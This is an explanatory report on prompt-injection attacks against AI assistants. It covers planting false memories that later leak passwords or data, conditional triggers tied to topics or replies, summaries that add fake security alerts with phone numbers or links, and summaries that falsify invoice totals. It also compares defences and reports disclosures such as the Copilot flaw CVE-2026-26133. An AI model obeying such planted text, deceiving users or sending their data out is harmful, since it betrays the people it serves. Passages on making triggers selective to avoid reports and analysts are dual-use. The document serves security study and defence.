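The researchers behind EchoLeak, an attack on the live Microsoft 365 Copilot product, used retrieval to reach more people. According to Evoke Security, they tied their planted text to questions that staff commonly ask, about onboarding, human resources and leave. Text planted on a rarer subject, such as changing a supplier's bank details, would reach only the few employees who ask about it, and they are probably the ones who can make the change.

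## How can an instruction wait for a later message or conversation?

In Rehberger's three-recipient test, each condition was already true or false when Copilot read the email. A planted instruction can also depend on something the user has not yet done. If it depends on the user's next message, it only has to stay in the context until the user replies. A later conversation won't include that context, so an instruction that depends on what the user does there works only if the assistant has stored it in persistent memory, which carries information between conversations.

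### A reply that stores a false memory

Rehberger used both kinds of delay in a 2025 demonstration on a live product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user gave Copilot a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote a normal summary, then asked whether the information had been helpful. Answering either yes or no made Copilot save a memory that Rehberger had written.

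That memory said that the user supposedly preferred to see passwords and codes in a web-page preview. When the user mentioned a password in a later conversation, Copilot produced the preview, which sent the password to Rehberger's server in a request for a file. The attack therefore had two activation conditions, the reply that made Copilot write the memory and the later mention of a password that made the memory harmful. Chang and colleagues also class it as an attack that modifies the assistant, because its effects outlast the conversation.

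The reply condition mattered mainly because it made the assistant save the memory just after the user had spoken, rather than while reading a stranger's document. Embrace The Red reports that this kind of delay often gets an action past an assistant's safeguards, and did so with Copilot.

The user's only clue was a line of small text reading "Memory updated". Microsoft's documentation still stated in April 2026 that changes to Copilot's memory left no entry in the audit log, so an administrator had even less evidence. Microsoft reported a fix for the memory writing in December 2025 and closed the data leak in March 2026.

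Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured this type of attack in the laboratory and named it "conditional command insertion". The planted text contains an instruction for the assistant to save something once the user gives a common affirmative reply. They tested it on OpenClaw and Hermes, two assistants that keep long-term memories and handle files, email and calendars, and compared it with a plain command to save similar content. The last column shows the product of the two measured rates.

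| Assistant and attack | Assistant saved the memory | Saved memory affected a later conversation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, plain command | 18% | 44% | About 8% |
| OpenClaw, conditional command | 68% | 14% | About 9% |
| Hermes, plain command | 43% | 86% | About 37% |
| Hermes, conditional command | 76% | 93% | About 70% |

On OpenClaw, making the instruction wait for a reply made the assistant almost four times as likely to save the memory, but the whole attack succeeded hardly more often. Perhaps the few unconditional commands that OpenClaw saved were unusually convincing. On Hermes, the condition roughly doubled overall success. Hermes puts its memory into the context at the start of every conversation, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search.

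Both assistants ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some tests the researchers gave the assistant the planted text as a labelled block instead of having it fetch the text. The comparison between attacks is probably more reliable than the individual percentages.

### Writing, retrieval and use

An attack through memory has three steps. The assistant must write the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and then act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations:

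M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the set of stored memories, and U is what the user supplies in the first conversation, including any document. The process W selects what to save, and M′ is the resulting memory. In the later conversation, the user supplies U′, R selects memories that seem relevant, and the model G produces the answer y. The attacker controls only the document in U and takes no part in the later steps.

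The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The attack works only if every step works, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of about 51%. A study that reports only how often an assistant saves a false memory can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

Products differ in how they save memories, and differ more in how they retrieve them. In some, the model calls a tool to save a memory. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT places every stored memory in the context. If so, retrieval always succeeds, and when a memory takes effect depends only on how the model interprets it. Other systems search for memories similar to the user's request, as a workplace assistant searches for documents.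 In these systems, a memory can take effect only when the request is on a related topic, even if the memory includes no such condition.

A stored instruction also gains authority. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many assistants insert memories into the system instructions, which the model is trained to give more weight than an email. Chang and colleagues note that this also weakens defences that restrict untrusted sources, because a rule from a stranger's email can return from memory as trusted guidance, which the defence doesn't restrict.

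### Rules that wait for a sensitive topic

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that take effect when the user raises a certain topic, using a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing a rule, and the assistant stores the rule when the user asks it to read the inbox. Each rule covers one of five topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. It tells the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker when the user later raises that topic.

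An attack counted as successful only if all the personal information in the message reached the attacker. Each figure averages 60 runs, with four test cases for each of the five topics and three runs per case. An automated search wrote the attack emails and revised them up to 40 times against practice cases before the researchers tried them on new cases. The assistant had 100 harmless conversations between the planted email and the sensitive question.

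| What the assistant remembers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with attacks written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| A list that the model edits | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Passages found by searching past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| As much recent conversation as fits | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The user raised the topic in every run, so these hit rates do not measure how often the assistant sent something out during the 100 harmless conversations. The GPT-5 column probably understates the risk to that model, since nobody adapted the attacks to it.

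The 100% result evidently depends a good deal on the order of a user's ordinary conversations, which an attacker cannot control. Das and colleagues repeated the test 20 times with the harmless conversations in random order. With recent conversation as the memory, 14 runs reached 100% and the rest came out substantially lower.

Trojan Hippo measures data theft. Das and colleagues mention phishing as a possible use of the stolen data but did not test it. One of the test messages about money includes the user's bank, savings, loan provider and outstanding balance. Someone with those details could write a far more convincing email about a missed payment than someone without them.

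### False memories with no stated condition

A planted memory can affect only certain conversations without containing the word "if". Pulipaka and colleagues planted false statements about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a particular address or for one brand of drink. Such a statement is irrelevant to most conversations, so its subject acts as an implicit condition.

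The laboratory tests used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200, what it does with its tools. When the model controlled the memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories in the first group and 91.5% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. When an attempt failed, Claude often refused openly, while other models silently ignored it.

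Product design accounts for part of that gap. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most of the memories about actions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests its training helped.

To test the later steps, the researchers started new conversations with the false memory already in place. Half of the requests were about the same subject as the memory. The last two columns below show the retrieval rate multiplied by the use rate.

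| Model and type of false memory | Saved | Retrieved and used, related request | Retrieved and used, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, what the assistant says | 99.8% | About 50% | About 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, what it does | 67.0% | About 85% | About 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, what it does | 6.5% | About 56% | About 1% |

The related column works like a hit rate and the unrelated column like a false-trigger rate. Retrieval and use both contribute to the wide gap between them. For memories about what the assistant says, the system retrieved 90% to 95% of them when the request was related and 3% to 8% when it was not. Once such a memory was in the context, the models used it in 42% to 85% of related conversations and at most 6% of unrelated ones. An attacker can therefore get a fairly narrow effect just by choosing a narrow subject. If an assistant put every memory into every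 context, retrieval would no longer filter them, but the model would still tend to ignore irrelevant ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first step. Once a false memory about actions was in its context and the request was related, it acted on the memory 60% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues give end-to-end rates across six models, counting all three steps. For related requests, the attacks changed what the assistant said in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and what it did in 3.0% to 66.0%. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1.0% and 5.0%, respectively. These rates are a better measure of overall risk than the 99.8%, which covers only the saving of the memory.

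The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. They chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not how common it is.

Dash and colleagues describe a false memory that could lead directly to phishing. A document about an office network includes the claim that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at an outside address. The assistant saves this as company policy and could repeat it to an employee who later asks about a connection problem. The document contains no command, so this is not strictly prompt injection. In attacks of this general type, OpenClaw saved the false memory 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. Once saved, the memory affected later conversations in 6% of cases on OpenClaw and 42% on Hermes. Multiplying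 these rates, less than 1% of attacks on OpenClaw and about 27% on Hermes would affect a later conversation.

### How selective a trigger can be

An attacker who can influence retrieval can make a planted memory even more selective. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked web agents, assistants that browse websites by looking at screenshots. They inserted a few entries of text and images into the agent's memory and designed a small picture as the trigger. When a page showed that picture, the memory search matched the screenshot to the planted entries and retrieved them. The search itself acted as the condition, as it does when a planted document is retrieved only for certain questions.

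One goal was phishing, which here meant redirecting the agent to a page the attacker chose. With the trigger on screen, the agents retrieved the planted memory in 91% to 99% of cases. The whole attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of cases with GPT-5.4, depending on the software around the model, and in as few as 46% with a small open model. Without the trigger, agents rarely retrieved the memory. An older attack that the researchers adapted for comparison also raised retrieval on ordinary pages.

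In one set of tests from the same experiments, the full attack succeeded 94% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the entry that matched the trigger, overall success fell to zero because the agent no longer retrieved the remaining entries. Those entries could still redirect the agent about 94% of the time if it saw them.

This is good evidence that a trigger can be selective, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Someone who can only send email cannot normally add entries to an assistant's memory or choose the images stored there. The trigger was also a picture designed for the search system, which is much easier to recognise reliably than a fact such as "the user works in payroll". The target was the agent, so the results do not show whether the attack would deceive a person.

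Zhang and colleagues also point to the agents' success at ordinary tasks, which did not fall consistently after the poisoning. This adds little, because success rates were low to begin with, and they fell from 18% to 12% in one case and rose from 24% to 41% in another. All the figures are close to multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that each is based on only 17 tasks.

### Newer models and fuller memories

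The newest results are in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a November laboratory study that mainly used GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistant worked through a series of tasks in separate sessions, and the material it read in the first session contained planted text. The paper's example is a false preference for copying outgoing invoices to an outside address. The preference applies to every outgoing invoice, with no further condition.

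In one comparison of five memory systems, four saved at least part of the planted text in about 98% of runs or more. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from a conversation and drops the rest, did so in 61%. Similarly, in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), every memory system tested saved the payload every time, except Mem0 and another system that also rewrites material before saving it. Rewriting gives little protection against an attacker who prepares for it, though. In the Trojan Hippo tests, where the search for attack emails took the memory system into account, the attacks succeeded against Mem0 at least 80% of the time on the two main models.

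Assistants often saved and retrieved the planted text without carrying out the attacker's goal. In four of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, the assistant carried out the goal in about a quarter of the later tasks for which it had retrieved planted text. In Mem0, it did so in about 14%. Across all later tasks, including those where it retrieved no planted text, the rate ranged from 8% to 21%. After an automated search improved the planted text for each system, that rate ranged from 9% to 46%.

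These rates look much lower than those from Trojan Hippo, but they do not show that newer models are safer. Das and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user raised the sensitive topic, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many where the planted goal was irrelevant. A selective attack should score low on the second measure because most tasks do not meet its condition.

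When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, the assistant carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never in the Letta system. Older memories seem to compete with the planted one for retrieval, or to affect how the system summarises it. Das and colleagues added their 100 harmless conversations after the attack and saw no steady decline. An assistant with a long history may therefore be harder to poison than a new one, though a low rate per task can still add up. In the Memora system, the assistant carried out the goal at least once in 45% of runs with a prefilled memory.

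How long a planted rule keeps working also depends on the product and the rule. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested rules with an explicit condition, such as the one that added an outside account to calendar invitations. After five harmless interactions, that rule's success rate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, fell from 97% to 93%. In OpenClaw, the success rate of a rule that copied outgoing emails fell from 37% to 10%. All of these tests began with the rule already in memory.

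### Where a defence can break the chain

Das and colleagues tested four defences. Two prevent the assistant from writing the payload, one makes the payload harder to retrieve in usable form, and one blocks the final action. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless conversations. Each range covers the kinds of memory the defence applies to. Utility is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

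| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Save only what the user types | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Save nothing from a conversation that read untrusted material | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Provable policy: block sending after contact with untrusted material | 0% | 51–71% |

The length limit was the weakest defence, because a short enough payload still fits. On the list that the model edits, attacks succeeded 85% of the time with or without it. Saving only the user's own words worked much better and kept most of the assistant's usefulness, but the assistant could no longer reliably recall its own earlier suggestions. On memory that searches past conversations, success at tasks that needed this recall fell from 95% to 25%. Das and colleagues did not apply this defence to the list that the model edits, because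 the planted text could still cause the model to use its memory tool.

Under the provable policy, software outside the model marks a conversation as tainted as soon as the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. The conversation stays tainted until it ends, and any memory saved while it is tainted is also tainted. The software blocks every tool that sends data out during a tainted conversation, so the policy does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

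Das and colleagues prove by contradiction that the attack cannot work under these rules. If the assistant sent the user's message to the attacker in a later conversation, that conversation must have been untainted for sending to be possible. But the payload came from an email, so the memory that contained it was tainted, and retrieving that memory would have tainted the conversation. The proof assumes that the marks follow the content everywhere, and it would fail if tainted text could enter an unmarked memory.

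The cost is that the assistant can no longer read the inbox and then send a message in the same conversation without someone stepping in. Two of the seven kinds of task dropped to zero for this reason. One of them was sending a reply whose whole content the user had supplied. An average hides this kind of failure, so Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean:

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

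Here u₁ to u₇ are the success rates for the seven kinds of task. As any one approaches zero, so does H. With memory that searches past conversations, the provable policy and the rule against saving from untrusted conversations both have an average utility of 71% and a harmonic mean of zero. The provable policy prevents the assistant from replying to email, while the other rule prevents it from remembering what an email said. Someone who uses the assistant only to read and sort mail might not notice that it can't reply, but someone who uses it to answer mail would find this intolerable.

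For misinformation and phishing, the provable policy has a more serious gap because it blocks tools that send data out but not the assistant's answer to its own user. A false memory that a supplier's bank details have changed could still appear in that answer, even in a tainted conversation. Das and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their 0% result does not cover it. The defences that stop the assistant from saving the payload would help against content-only manipulation as well as data theft, so they look better suited to this problem despite their slightly higher attack success rates.

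Developers can also tell the model in its system instructions not to form memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple version of this instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about what the assistant says. A version refined by automated search cut this to 1.2%. Against attacks adapted to the defence, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero even then. Such instructions can evidently work very well on some models, but developers would have to test them on the model their product uses.

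Such instructions also have to be in place before the attack. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested a reminder, placed before and after the user's request, against the calendar rule. In Claude Code, the reminder reduced how often the rule was saved from 83% to 7% when the planted text was in a PDF, but only from 97% to 84% when it was in plain text. The reminder also included an instruction to ask before following a stored rule to disclose anything. Once the rule was in Claude Code's memory, it worked 96.7% of the time both with and without the reminder.

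The remaining remedy is to find and delete the false memory, which may take more than one deletion. An assistant that acts on a planted rule may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the rule. Yang and colleagues traced these copies in all five memory systems. In one of them, A-MEM, they looked at later tasks that retrieved planted material after the improved attacks. In 63% of those tasks, the assistant retrieved at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Deleting only the original entry would have left these other entries in place.

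## How does an assistant's summary become a phishing message?

Phishing through an assistant requires only one email and one request to summarize it, with no stored memory or second conversation. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated this on live versions of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. None of the attacks described below depended on who the reader was.

### From an ordinary email to a false alert

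*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a typical case, which affected Gemini for Workspace, the assistant that Google builds into Gmail and its office software. An outside researcher reported the flaw to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme managed by Marco Figueroa that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products.

The attacker sends an email that looks ordinary but contains a command to Gemini that the recipient can't see. The recipient opens the email and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the command, and follows the command by adding a warning to the end of its summary. The warning says someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password and gives a phone number to call. If the recipient calls, the attacker can ask for the password or talk them into something else.

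The command was unconditional, so any recipient who asked for a summary could have received the warning. Figueroa thinks Gemini gave the command higher priority because its wording imitated an administrator's instruction. The rest of the summary can be accurate, which probably helps the attacker, because a user who compares the first few lines with the email will find nothing wrong.

### What changes compared with ordinary phishing

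An ordinary phishing email that claims to come from Google has to look like it does, so the attacker may forge the sender's address, copy the logo and disguise a link. A filter or a careful reader can catch any of these. In the Gemini attack, the email doesn't pretend to be from Google, so it can come from a stranger's real address. The false claim to be from Google appears only in the summary, which Google's own product displays.

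Trust transfer is the credibility a message gains because the assistant, rather than its real sender, presents it. Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, considers it the most interesting part of the problem. Underhill (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that Ahmeti believes people have spent years learning to distrust suspicious emails but don't apply that distrust to an assistant's summaries. This is plausible, but Permiso's published work includes no experiment with users, so it doesn't show how much credibility an alert gains.

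| | Ordinary phishing email | Manipulated email summary | Manipulated web page summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to be speaking | The forged sender | The assistant or its maker | The assistant or its maker |
| What the user sees in the original | The lure | An ordinary email | An ordinary page |
| What an email filter can inspect | Sender, wording, links and attachments | The same, plus the planted text if the filter looks for it | Nothing |
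| What the user must do first | Open the email | Ask for a summary | Visit the page and ask for a summary |

Figueroa writes that the email looks like harmless prose to spam filters because the attack needs no link or attachment. Filters could detect more of these attacks, though, since the planted text is in the email itself. Figueroa recommends that security teams strip invisible text from incoming mail and scan Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Scanning the output would work however the attacker hid the command, but it would also flag accurate summaries of genuine security notices.

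The attacker also takes on two new risks: the recipient may never ask for a summary, and the assistant may ignore the command. For each email sent, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(summary requested) × P(alert added) × P(user acts)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 ordinary phishing emails, filters let 20% through, and 3% of the people who receive one act on it. That gives 6 victims. Now suppose the attacker sends 1,000 emails with planted text and filters let 90% through. If 20% of recipients ask for a summary, the assistant adds the alert 30% of the time, and 10% of the people who see it act on it, there are about 5 victims. In this invented example, much better delivery and a far more convincing alert only make up for the extra steps.

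Figueroa rated the Gemini attack a moderate risk for a similar reason. Attackers could send it in bulk, but it worked only if the user did something. The risk would rise if a mail program summarised every message automatically. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack would then produce 27 victims.

### From false bank details to a false warning

About a year before 0DIN published the Gemini case, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity showed at the August 2024 Black Hat conference how an email could take over a victim's Copilot. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* describes two of the examples. In one, Copilot replaced one set of bank details with another. In the other, it presented a fake Microsoft login page that would collect the victim's password. The victim didn't have to open the email, because Copilot searched the user's mail by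 itself.

The victim had to ask a question that the attacker had anticipated, so the attack depended on the question's subject rather than the reader's identity. The subject mattered either because of how Copilot retrieved the email or because of how Bargury worded it. Copilot has changed so much since 2024 that the demonstration is now mainly of historical interest.

HiddenLayer, another security company, had demonstrated phishing through Gemini in Gmail before the 0DIN case. Google classed some of the outputs in that research as intended behaviour, but its position had changed by the time of the 0DIN disclosure on 10 July 2025. A month earlier, it had published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which treats malicious instructions in emails, documents and calendar invitations as a growing threat.

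According to Tom's Guide, Google answered questions about the Gemini case by pointing to that post. Google said it was already adding some of the defences and would soon add others, and that it had no evidence of anyone using this attack in practice. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) adds that Google trains its models to resist malicious instructions and Gemini removes suspicious links from email summaries.

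Removing links would not have stopped the original attack, which used a phone number. It might not stop a version with a link either, because Gemini has to recognise the link as suspicious. In a test described in Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, a reporter got Gemini to show a false password warning containing a link.

Google now describes more protections than it did then. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may show a warning, leave suspicious content out of its answer, or decline to summarise a set of emails if one of them is malicious. Google does not appear to have published a retest of the 0DIN attack, so it is unclear how reliably these measures stop it. Google writes in a later post on Workspace that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve'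 and move on".

### Three ways of asking Copilot for the same summary

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, describes how Copilot's Outlook button, Outlook chat pane and Teams version differed. The planted commands were unconditional.

Copilot detected a short, blatant command and refused to summarise the email. Results varied when the researchers used a longer, more realistic email. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more resistant, though it followed the planted instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text. In the main demonstration, that text was a security alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link for securing the account.

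Permiso gives no success rates, so the tests show only that the attack was possible and that the three versions differed. Permiso also points out that most users think of Copilot as a single product and will use whichever version gives them an answer. If Outlook declines to summarise an email, an employee in a hurry may try Teams, which was the weakest of the three.

The alert's link could also carry private information. In one test, Copilot followed the planted text, looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link. Clicking the link could send that content to the attacker, even if the user never typed a password. Permiso notes that the outcome would depend on the user's permissions, how the program displayed the link, and other security controls.

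Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft began releasing fixes in February and told Permiso on 11 March that the fixes had reached every affected version. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE as *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), describes a malicious email that makes Copilot present "authoritative-looking phishing messages". It rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. The 20 affected products are the phone and tablet versions of apps such as Outlook, Teams and Word, along with Outlook for Mac. Customers have to install the updates, so anyone still using an old version may be exposed.

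According to Permiso, Microsoft found that the way some programs displayed and handled links had contributed to the problem. If the fix changed only this, it could stop links from leaking data, but the model could still repeat a false alert, perhaps one with a phone number. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a retest that would confirm whether it can.

Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same assessment on 16 March, according to the flaw's catalogue entry in GCVE (2026). Both assessments were made within days of publication, and they could have missed attacks because an employee who called a false support line might never connect the call with a summary. A statistical forecast stored with the entry in November put the chance of exploitation over the following 30 days at about 0.5%.

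Another Copilot flaw became public on 7 May 2026. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (stack.watch, 2026) places it in the same broad class, command injection, though the description does not mention phishing.

### When the planted text is on a web page

Email passes through systems designed to catch phishing, but a web page that the user chooses to visit does not. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, reports demonstrations on the live ChatGPT website using two kinds of page. One was the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the other was an article the researchers hosted themselves. They opened each page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary.

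ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added text that the researchers had planted in it. In one case, this was a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, followed by a link. The planted command mentioned summarising, but this did not distinguish one reader from another.

Part of the problem was how ChatGPT's website displayed the answer. ChatGPT writes links and images in Markdown, a notation that the website converts into clickable links and pictures. The website did this even when the links or images came from the summarised page, and did not label their source. Firefox only passed the page to ChatGPT, so Permiso does not consider this a flaw in the browser.

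Images gave the attacker two further options, one of which was a QR code for the user to scan with a phone. On a computer, a user can hover over a link to see its address, a company can block known phishing sites, and a password manager may not fill in a password on the wrong site. Opening the address on a phone bypasses these checks on the computer.

The attacker's other option was to learn who was reading. Displaying an image sent a request to the attacker's server, which revealed the user's internet address and browser type, and the time of the answer. The attacker could use this to confirm that a particular target had read the page through ChatGPT, then send that person a more specific message. An attacker might therefore personalise an attack without relying on the model to judge a condition.

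An attacker cannot deliver a web page to a chosen person's inbox. The target has to visit the page and ask for a summary, so the attack suits pages that many people read or that a particular group needs for its work.

OpenAI's handling of the report was less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso submitted it on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI marked it "not reproducible" the next day, saying the report lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI classed first as "not applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem, but does not show whether it planned a fix. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published its findings three weeks later.

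CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix in the six months since, but it may have changed the website without saying so.

### What a condition could add: inference

Nobody appears to have published a test of a phishing alert that an assistant shows only to certain readers. The value of restricting the alert this way has to be inferred from the unconditional demonstrations, Rehberger's three-recipient email, and research on ordinary phishing.

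Conditional instructions would likely let an attacker fit the lure to the reader's job. The published attacks used alerts about passwords and new devices, which could apply to almost anyone. An alert about confirming this month's salary file would be more convincing to someone in payroll and would make no sense to most other employees.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that personal details matter. Its 7,700 participants received phishing emails that were either generic or tailored by a language model, using information found by searching the web for the recipient's email address. Tailoring almost tripled the share of people who clicked, whether people or a language model had written the generic emails. The study tested ordinary emails, so the effect could be smaller for an alert in an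 assistant's summary, which may seem credible even without personal details.

If the effect did carry over, an unreliable condition could still help the attacker reach a chosen group. Suppose 1,000 employees ask their assistants to summarise the same shared document, and 50 of them work in payroll. The table compares a general alert with one meant only for payroll. The assumptions are that the condition lowers payroll staff's chance of seeing the alert from 60% to 40%, that 1% of other staff see it by mistake, and that a lure suited to the reader triples the chance that they act on it.

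| Invented example | General alert, no condition | Payroll alert, with condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll staff who see the alert | 30 | 20 |
| Other staff who see the alert | 570 | About 10 |
| Chance that a payroll employee who sees it acts | 3% | 9% |
| Payroll staff who act | About 1 | About 2 |
| Other staff who act | About 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| People who see the alert and do not act | 582 | About 27 |

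The condition roughly doubles the number of victims in payroll, though at a hit rate of 20% the number there would be the same with or without it. It also loses almost all the victims outside payroll. An attacker who wants as many passwords as possible should therefore prefer the general alert, which may be why the published demonstrations didn't need conditions. A condition makes sense only if a few people are worth far more to the attacker than the rest, or if staying unnoticed is very important.

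The last row shows why it might help the attacker stay unnoticed. Anyone who sees the alert and does not act on it could report it. If each of them had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the company would have a 99.7% chance of receiving at least one report about the general alert, but only about a 24% chance for the payroll alert.

A condition could also mislead whoever investigates a report. Suppose a payroll employee forwards the email to the security team, and an analyst asks an assistant to summarise it. The analyst does not work in payroll, so the summary is normal, and the analyst may conclude that the employee misread something.

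Normal summaries can mislead an analyst even when the injected command has no condition. If an unconditional command works 30% of the time, five summaries will all be normal in about 17% of cases. If the command has a condition and still runs for only 0.3% of the readers it excludes, the figure rises to about 98%. Repeating the request would then be almost useless unless the analyst used the employee's own account and the same wording.

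The analyst could still easily see the planted instruction by reading the underlying text of the email. A condition therefore helps the attacker only against an investigator who repeats the request without examining the source. The condition might even reveal whom the attacker was targeting, which an unconditional command would not.

### What could work against the attacker: inference

The attacker usually can't know which user details the assistant has. Copilot had the user's job title when Rehberger tested it, but a person using ChatGPT to summarise a public page may have told it nothing about their job. The attacker gets no error message if the condition fails, and would find it hard to tell whether it failed or the reader never asked for a summary.

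The invented hit rate of 40% may also be too high, because a job title is harder to match than the exact names in Rehberger's test. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured high success rates on live products, but those rates do not apply directly here because the attacks took effect only after the user's next message. An alert in the first summary would appear while the assistant was still handling a stranger's text, so any safeguard that becomes stricter at that stage would still be in force.

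If an attacker has the targets' email addresses, sending each target a separate email with unconditional commands would often be simpler than using conditional instructions. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of tailoring an email at about $0.03, or roughly $30 for 1,000 people. This approach also would not require the assistant to have any information about its user.

A condition might still help with email that people are likely to forward. Without one, even a command tailored to the victim would work just as readily on the assistant of a security analyst who received the forwarded email.

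## How are summaries and recommendations made misleading?

A phishing alert in a summary works only if the reader clicks the link or calls the number, but a false summary can work without containing a request. For example, someone who reads the wrong total for an invoice may pay the wrong amount.

### An invoice with the wrong total

In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice for $500, but the invoice contains a planted instruction to report a total of $50. An assistant that obeyed would still summarise the invoice and send nothing to anyone, but the total would be false. This is content-only manipulation, which changes what the assistant says, or the details it passes to a tool, but not which actions it takes. The instruction has no condition, so it applies to everyone who asks for a summary.

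*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker has planted a false correction to the bill, so the assistant calculates half of the wrong total. It uses the right payment tool and pays the right person. A safeguard that checks only which tools the assistant uses would let the payment through.

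A summary can mislead in at least four ways.

| Type of manipulation | Invented example, using one invoice | What might alert the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | The summary gives the total as $50 | The invoice shows a different figure |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the fee for late payment | Nothing in the summary itself |
| Slanted recommendation | The assistant advises staying with this supplier and ignores a cheaper one | The advice seems one-sided, if the reader knows the market |
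| Refusal to show content | The assistant claims it can't open the invoice | The summary is missing |

A refusal is the easiest to notice, but the reader may blame the software. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because an omission leaves a checker no words to compare with the source.

### Forcepoint's email test

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a 2026 laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint. The researchers built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, for a summary. They wrote two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained text hidden from the recipient, with false details and an unconditional instruction to the model not to mention the visible ones.

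The researchers summarised each email ten times, having decided beforehand what would count as success.

| What the summary contained | Ordinary email | Email with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date of 3 September 2026, 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline of 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

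The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the altered summaries mentioned that the email contained conflicting information, so a reader would have had to open the email to find the error.

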